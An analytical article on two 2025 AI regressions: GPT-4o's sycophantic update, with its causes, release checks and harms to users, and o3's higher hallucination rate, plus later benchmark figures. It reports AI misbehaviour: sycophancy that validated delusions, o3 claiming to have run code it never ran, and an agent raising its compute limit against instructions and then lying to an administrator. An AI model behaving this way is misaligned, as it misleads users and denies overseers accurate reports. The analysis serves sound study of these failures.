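### How the training went wrong

On 29 April, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and so produced answers that were supportive but disingenuous. It gave a more detailed and cautious explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (information from a user's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined.

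One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams examining HH found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

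A new signal can weaken an old one because the total reward is a weighted combination. Here is an invented example, since OpenAI has not disclosed its weights or scores. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback carries a share *w* of the weight and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

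flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, which means when *w* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

In this example, the same training procedure discourages flattery below the threshold and encourages it above, so a modest change in the weights can reverse its effect.

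The example also shows how two changes can each pass a test and fail together. Suppose each change moves 20% of the weight to a signal that scores the two answers as user feedback does. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI did not say that its changes to memory and data affected the reward in this way, so this is only one way that harmless-looking changes could have added up.

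### Whether user feedback and memory cause sycophancy

Later research partly supports OpenAI's explanation. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The closest to ChatGPT's ratings is Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on two competing answers. Users preferred the more validating answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. Much of this 8.6-point gap came from cases where agreeing was right, but the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. In a third dataset, which sampled annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, the same gap was slightly negative (−2.3 points). So user votes do not always reward flattery, but they can reward it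 strongly in the conversations where it does most harm.

Training a model on automated graders' scores can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges score answers for values such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained versions of a small Llama model on the scores. Versions trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions whose rubrics played them down.

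*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) questions whether training on human preferences is the main source of sycophancy. The paper reports results from three sycophancy benchmarks on three open model families with released checkpoints from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

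This does not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause in the GPT-4o case. Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy first appears, using small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The April case was a sharp increase between two versions of a model that was already sycophantic, and employees traced the increase to the feedback weighting. The study does make it doubtful that removing the signal would bring a model's sycophancy close to zero.

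Memory's effect on sycophancy varies by model, so OpenAI's caution about it looks justified. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations that carried someone else's persona also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that synthetic past conversations raised the agreement score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 0.053, lowered that of GPT-5.1 by 0.088, and barely changed that of Claude Sonnet 4.

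### What each release check showed

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

The offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those from the tests of behaviour, "generally looked good". OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

Expert testers then tried the model by talking to it, a step OpenAI calls a vibe check, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top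 language. Three employees told them that the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI were calling the problem sycophancy before the launch, even if it never became a formal finding.

The safety evaluations, the only checks designed to block a release, focused mostly on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, HH came from a handful of candidates that had scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. High scores on those tests were little evidence against sycophancy, which harms users who have no bad intentions. It tends to show in what the model endorses over a conversation, so a test of refusals will not detect it.

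The last test was an A/B test, in which OpenAI looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. The results were positive, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

But this test was a poor check on the training, because both relied on user ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then took good ratings as a sign that the training had worked. Learning to flatter users would therefore improve the model's results on the test.

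*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed the same problem in an experiment. About 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

OpenAI's managers then had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease. They launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Commercial measures probably also influenced them. By April 2025, ChatGPT's daily and weekly return rates had become important measures for the product team, and HH did well on them. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the human testers' judgment.

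OpenAI had the means to build a sycophancy test. Its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring (copying the user's manner or views) and emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. According to VentureBeat's article on the rollback, an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already published one called syco-bench.

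Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had sycophancy tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asked what they would have shown. A bad score might not have stopped the release, since in April 2025 OpenAI did not block launches over hallucination or deception results.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account OpenAI made these commitments:

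- It would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions and even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before release.
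- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure more carefully how well models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback and let users choose among several default personalities.

The first commitment matters most because it lets OpenAI stop a release over a behaviour problem instead of only reporting it. It also lets OpenAI count testers' impressions, the evidence it had set aside. But OpenAI named no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how large a decline would stop a launch.

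Part of OpenAI's follow-up was a sycophancy score in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. In October OpenAI added a test set for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and more than 170 mental health experts helped it improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Even with that test in place, the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored slightly worse on emotional reliance. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch.

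### Sycophancy in later ChatGPT models

Outside researchers have confirmed OpenAI's report that sycophancy fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the size of the drop depends on how people access the model.

The most detailed independent comparison is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at Princeton. The team tested GPT-4o and the fast GPT-5 model through both the ChatGPT website, which ordinary users see, and the API, the programming interface through which most researchers test models. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and interface. Another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, grandiose delusions or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded every answer for four bad behaviours, including sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting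 outside help.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly at the start of conversations, while GPT-5 did so more as they went on, which is better when a user is getting worse.

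The study is small and its simulated users are extreme, so its rates do not apply to ordinary use. The human graders also agreed with each other only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the separate behaviours. But the direction of the result was the same with every grader, and it matches OpenAI's own result.

The difference between the website and the API is more troubling for anyone checking a developer's claims. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, although OpenAI offers those API versions for evaluating the ChatGPT models. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October results for GPT-5 through the API with another benchmark's results from mid-August. The model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but good behaviour outweighed bad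 by a similar margin in October. OpenAI had updated the default GPT-5 model on 3 October, which may explain some of the change, but an outside tester would have seen the same model name on both dates.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. GPT-5.4, a newer ChatGPT model, ranked in the middle, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. Many models were more sycophantic in personal conflicts than in workplace ones.

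Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. This result does not fit the claim that each new model is less sycophantic than the last, or the fear that commercial pressure makes each one more so.

Results also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. The benchmark syco-bench has separate tests for behaviours such as taking the user's side in a dispute, mirroring the user and accepting delusions. *PARROT* (2025) reports that scores on these tests correlate only weakly with one another (below 0.3), so a model can improve on one and not on the others. Another benchmark, SycEval, which challenges a model's answers to maths and medical questions, found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

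Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued in a post that VentureBeat quoted that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was so bad at it. He said future models would flatter in ways that are harder to detect. If he is right, a falling score on a test of obvious flattery could mean that the flattery had become subtler.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

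OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some had grown attached to the older model. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, a check it had not made in April. The check was needed because earlier research that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic and less accurate.

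The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was probably a few hundred thousand people. The model stayed available through the API, so other companies' products could keep using it.

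### Harm to users

The best evidence of harm concerns GPT-4o, or ChatGPT in general, over many months, so it does not show what HH did in the few days it was the default model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, weeks before the April update, and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

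Other suits followed. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI over how ChatGPT wins users' trust, responds to vulnerable people and protects children (Open Magazine, 2026, *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). These allegations are not evidence that sycophancy caused the harm.

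Collections of cases have the same limit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 sets of chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. All 19 contained signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged or helped to create. The researchers chose the logs because harm had occurred, so they show how such conversations develop but not how common they are. From conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

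*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes can still become highly confident of something false by talking to a chatbot that leans towards agreement. Sycophancy is therefore enough in principle to cause such a spiral, without any illness or carelessness on the user's part. The model does not show how often this happens.

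Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy, though on milder outcomes. In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed their conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues also found that, across 11 widely used models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did.

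More reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. They gave 1,500 people decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy, and recorded which way each person was leaning before some of them talked to the chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The conversations still narrowed the difference between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions considerations that people have overlooked. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this benefit shrank and people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

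The two studies are compatible because they use different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with none. A sycophantic chatbot can be better than no chatbot and still be worse than a franker one. A regression is measured against the previous version, so the relevant finding for April 2025 is that extra sycophancy reduced the benefit. Neither study included long conversations with people in crisis, where the most serious reported harms occurred.

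### Whether it was a safety failure

Some people saw the episode as a personality fault. Willison praised OpenAI's second account and compared it to a report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The examples that spread most widely were funny, and the fix was a change of tone. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled style and found it useful for brainstorming. If sycophancy is a matter of manners, the update was merely annoying, and the case does not contradict the claim that each release is safer.

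OpenAI wrote that the update had done more than flatter users, and that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It said it needed to treat such problems as "launch-blocking like we do other safety risks". It also said that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

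OpenAI's position is stronger. The same behaviour led the model to praise both a joke business and a user who claimed to have paranoid delusions, and a model cannot reliably tell which user is joking. The people most at risk are also the least likely to notice that the agreement is unearned. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those most vulnerable to constant validation include people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the population. The objection is right, however, that nobody has shown how much harm HH itself caused.

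The label also affects how a company responds to a warning. If testers say that a model feels slightly off and the company treats this as a personality issue, the preferences of thousands of users in an A/B test outweigh the testers' view. If the company treats it as a safety issue, the same remark is a reason to hold the release until someone finds out what is wrong.

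## o3's hallucination rate, a regression published at launch

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, eight days before it began rolling out the GPT-4o update. In the system card, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA. Because OpenAI measured this regression itself and users did not have to uncover it, the evidence is much firmer than any in the GPT-4o case. People disagree about what the result means, since o3 also got more answers right.

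### What PersonQA measured

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test meant to provoke hallucinations. It pairs questions about people with publicly available facts. For each model, OpenAI reports accuracy, which is how often it answers correctly, and the hallucination rate. The card gives the same figures for SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on many subjects. The last two rows for each test below are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

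| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| | Remainder, presumably unanswered | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| | Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| | Remainder, presumably unanswered | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| | Wrong, as a share of answers given | 48% | 51% | 80% |

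These calculations assume that correct and hallucinated answers are both shares of all questions. The card's wording is confusing, because it describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If both figures were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to about 100% for every model, but o1's add up to 63%. They make sense as shares of all questions, with the rest left unanswered. OpenAI later published three shares for o4-mini on SimpleQA that add up to 100%, which fits this reading.

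OpenAI explained the result by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It described the effect as minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said more research was needed to understand the cause. The table shows that o3 did answer more of the PersonQA questions, leaving about one in twelve unanswered, compared with more than a third for o1.

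OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse than both larger models because small models know less and tend to hallucinate more. o4-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones to questions about people. But the table leaves out o3-mini, the natural predecessor of o4-mini, so the card doesn't show whether o4-mini was a regression.

### Worse, or just readier to answer

A user who put 100 PersonQA questions to each model would get 63 answers from o1, 16 of them wrong, and 92 answers from o3, 33 of them wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −*k*. The average scores per question are

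o1: 0.47 − 0.16k

o3: 0.59 − 0.33k

and they are equal when 0.12 = 0.17k, so *k* is about 0.71. If a wrong answer costs more than about 0.71 of what a right one is worth, o1 scores better. o4-mini scores below o1 at every value of *k*, because it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

Treating o3 as o1 plus some extra answers gives the same threshold. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong, so on net about 41% of the extra answers were right. They are useful to someone who can easily check them, such as a researcher looking for leads. For someone who doesn't check, they are a net benefit only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. That seems unlikely for claims about real people, where a false one can link the wrong person to a crime or an affair.

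Other comparisons make o3 look worse. With o1's PersonQA figures from December 2024 (55% correct and 20% hallucinated), the break-even value of *k* falls from 0.71 to about 0.31. On SimpleQA it is about 0.29, since o3's accuracy rose two points and its rate of wrong answers rose seven. OpenAI was right that the change on SimpleQA was smaller, but o3 added fewer correct answers there for each additional wrong one.

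Willison found the jump from 0.16 to 0.33 interesting but was unsure that it justified "dozens of headlines" about o3 and o4-mini hallucinating far more than earlier models. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The card he quoted on 21 April had no SimpleQA figures, but the current version includes them.

His caution is fair when applied to the headlines. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, and a test designed to provoke hallucinations is a poor measure of how often they occur in ordinary use. But chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap, which would be statistically significant even if PersonQA had only 100 questions. Some outside evidence also suggests that o3 made things up unusually often. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, a medical study of models that look for the root causes of safety incidents, found fabricated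 or inaccurate information in 61% of cases for o3, compared with 32% for GPT-4o, 29% for Grok 3 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not include o1, so it supports the view that o3 was unreliable but doesn't confirm the regression.

o3 is a safety regression, since it did clearly worse than o1 on the same test in the same card. It is also a change in willingness to answer, and the two descriptions don't conflict. A model that answers when it should hold back is less safe to rely on, even if it knows more. Nor can a user see which answers are the extra ones, because a guess about someone's career reads just like a fact about it.

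The figures don't show whether o3 was any worse than o1 at judging its own knowledge. If o1 had also answered 92 of every 100 questions, its error rate would have risen, because it would have been answering questions it had declined as too uncertain, and it might have given more wrong answers than o3. Finding out would require testing both models with the same explicit penalty for errors, and the card doesn't include such a test.

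Most of the rest of the card was neutral or favourable to o3. OpenAI judged it roughly level with o1 at refusing harmful requests. o3 responded safely to every prompt in a set of human-written jailbreaks, against 97% for o1, and was much better at declining to identify people in photographs under adversarial prompts (95% against 77%). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found less scheming in its tests of o3 than in those of o1. Someone who gave each test equal weight could therefore reasonably have called o3 the safer model, even though the same card reported that its hallucination rate had doubled.

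### Invented actions

PersonQA covers false statements about people, while Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, looked at false statements o3 made about itself. Transluce tested a pre-release version in more than 1,000 conversations, some led by people and others by AI agents it had built to investigate models. It then searched the transcripts for surprising behaviour with Docent, its own analysis tool.

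The model often claimed to have done things it had not done, and justified the claims at length when challenged. Although it had no tool for running code in these conversations, it said that it had run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce found 71 transcripts with claims of this kind. These claims matter more than ordinary factual errors because a user who is told the model ran a calculation has a reason to skip checking it.

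Transluce suggested two causes that apply particularly to OpenAI's reasoning models. One is reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final result. Such training does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot solve a problem, and may reward it for pretending to use a tool if that leads to the right answer. The other is that the model loses its private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asks how it arrived at an answer, it has to produce a plausible story. Both are hypotheses that Transluce could not test without access to OpenAI's training.

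The Transluce study is weaker evidence of a regression than PersonQA. Transluce also found false claims about capabilities in o1 and o3-mini, and its conversations sought out bad behaviour, so the 71 transcripts do not give a rate for ordinary use. The system card includes a similar case from Apollo, in which an agent had a limit of 100 computing credits and was told not to change it. The agent raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original allowance and invented another explanation.

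### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

In September 2025, five months after the card called for more research, OpenAI and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech published a paper with a general theory of hallucination. It does not try to explain o3 in particular. The first part covers how false statements arise in a base model, and the second covers why post-training fails to remove them.

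The first part connects writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are false, and use the base model to sort them, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model often sorts wrongly, it must also often write falsehoods. Formally,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where *err* is the share of the model's output that is false, *err_iiv* is its error rate at sorting ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data. Training on next-word prediction tends to keep δ small.

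A question about someone's birthday illustrates the bound. It has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 20% of statements about birthdays and δ is zero, then at least 0.40 − 2/364, or about 39%, of its responses will be false. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has not seen. A related result gives a rough minimum error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

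Post-training ought to teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. The second part of the paper argues that the tests developers use to judge models reward guessing instead. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring. The paper states as a formal result that abstaining is never the best response under this type of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

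Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so over time they select models that guess. OpenAI's researchers looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. They argued that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh them.

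Their remedy is to penalise errors in the main tests and tell the model how large the penalty is. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing has a positive expected score only when

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A penalty of 1 means that the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident, and a penalty of 3 raises the bar to 75%. The break-even penalty of 0.71 between o1 and o3 corresponds to a bar of about 41%, the same as the share of o3's extra answers that were right.

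A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026), tested part of this by giving four leading models the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. These are the average scores for GPT-5.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the safeguard |
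|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing, model not told | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Errors cost 1 point, model not told | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Errors cost nothing, model told | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Errors cost 1 point, model told | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A developer who looked only at the top row would reject the safeguard, even though the second row shows that it removes many errors. The other three models followed the same pattern. When the question included the rule, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty. But part of the gain in the third row comes from the experiment's design, because in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

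### Objections to the argument

The theory does not fully explain o3's hallucination rate. o1 and o3 faced much the same benchmarks, so the incentive those benchmarks create cannot by itself explain why o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. One candidate for what changed is heavier reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which would apply the same incentive more strongly, as Transluce suggested. OpenAI has not said whether this happened. In its summary of the September paper, OpenAI said that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The experiment on SimpleQA shows which models a given score would favour, but not how any developer trained one.

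*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the incentive to guess comes from human ratings as well as benchmark scoring, because the people whose ratings train reward models often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, a developer could rewrite every public test and still train its models to bluff. GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal shows how strong the pressure from human ratings can be.

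Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. The paper on fundamental limits holds that the limits of models and flaws in their data guarantee a certain baseline. OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. Its example is a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but few people would use it. The developer of a model that must answer open questions on any subject has to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid a wrong one, and o1 and o3 reflect different choices.

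Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores how serious an error is and leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess". They also acknowledge that real users seldom say how confident they want a model to be. A model could therefore learn to abstain when a test announces a penalty for wrong answers but keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

### GPT-5 and the return of "I don't know"

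GPT-5's reasoning model made far fewer false claims than o3, and its small version abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA comparison. They first asked the questions normally, then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| SimpleQA answers | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
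| Normal: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Told to guess: correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |

When instructed to guess in one added sentence, the two models performed almost identically. GPT-5-mini's advantage came almost entirely from abstaining more often. This is still a real gain in safety, because most users will never add that sentence. But a later round of training could undo the gain without the model losing any knowledge, much as o3 lost o1's caution.

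The full-sized GPT-5 was less cautious on the same test. It scored 0.49 without a penalty for wrong answers and 0.05 with one, which implies that it got about 44% of the questions wrong. That is below o3's 51% and the same as o1's 44%, but the comparison is rough because the test settings differed.

Independent tests of GPT-5 give mixed results, depending on how much information the model has about the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of bacteria that do not exist and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the names as unknown, while the worst model managed 8%. Invented species are a relatively easy case because the model has no information about them. Questions are harder when it has some information but perhaps not enough. OpenAI makes a similar point about language, noting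 that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, while one with a little has to judge how confident to be.

### AA-Omniscience and the figures for late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on these harder cases, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no search tools. They are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1.

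The benchmark's hallucination rate uses a different denominator from PersonQA's. It is

wrong / (partly correct + wrong + abstained)

or the share of the questions a model did not get fully right on which it gave a wrong answer. PersonQA's rate is a share of all questions. The AA-Omniscience rate is therefore a measure of how a model behaves when it doesn't know, and it can be very high for a model that is usually right. Applied to the April 2025 PersonQA figures, this formula gives about 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. o3 now comes out as the worst of the three, because it had the fewest questions left on which to hold back and guessed on most of them.

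GPT-5 did badly on this measure. At its high reasoning setting, it got 39% of the questions right, tied for the best accuracy in the launch results, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions, after being told not to guess. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best net score, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead a few days later, with a net score of 13, because it knew more. Its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best. Those figures imply that it still gave wrong answers to between 80% and 90% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

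Net scores rose substantially over the following year. By around September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy shows that it answered about 24% of questions wrongly, or nearly three quarters of those it failed to get right. The top models' gains had come mostly from greater knowledge, and much less from reduced guessing. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because it abstained on almost everything.

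OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra improved within hours of its release. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2%, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available models perform. The revision increased the reported reduction in hallucinations from 66% to 79%. Both versions show a large improvement, but the change is a reason to prefer an outside test when one exists.

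That outside test was less favorable to the next model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. The firm's late-October results were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

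GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that most of its answers are false. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions. A model with the same accuracy and Argon's 4% rate would be wrong on fewer than 2%. That difference matters a great deal to a lawyer or doctor who cannot check each reply. Google's figures also suggest that capable models need not guess heavily, given how often Gemini 3 Pro had guessed a year before. However, the benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, so the two years' rates may not be strictly comparable.

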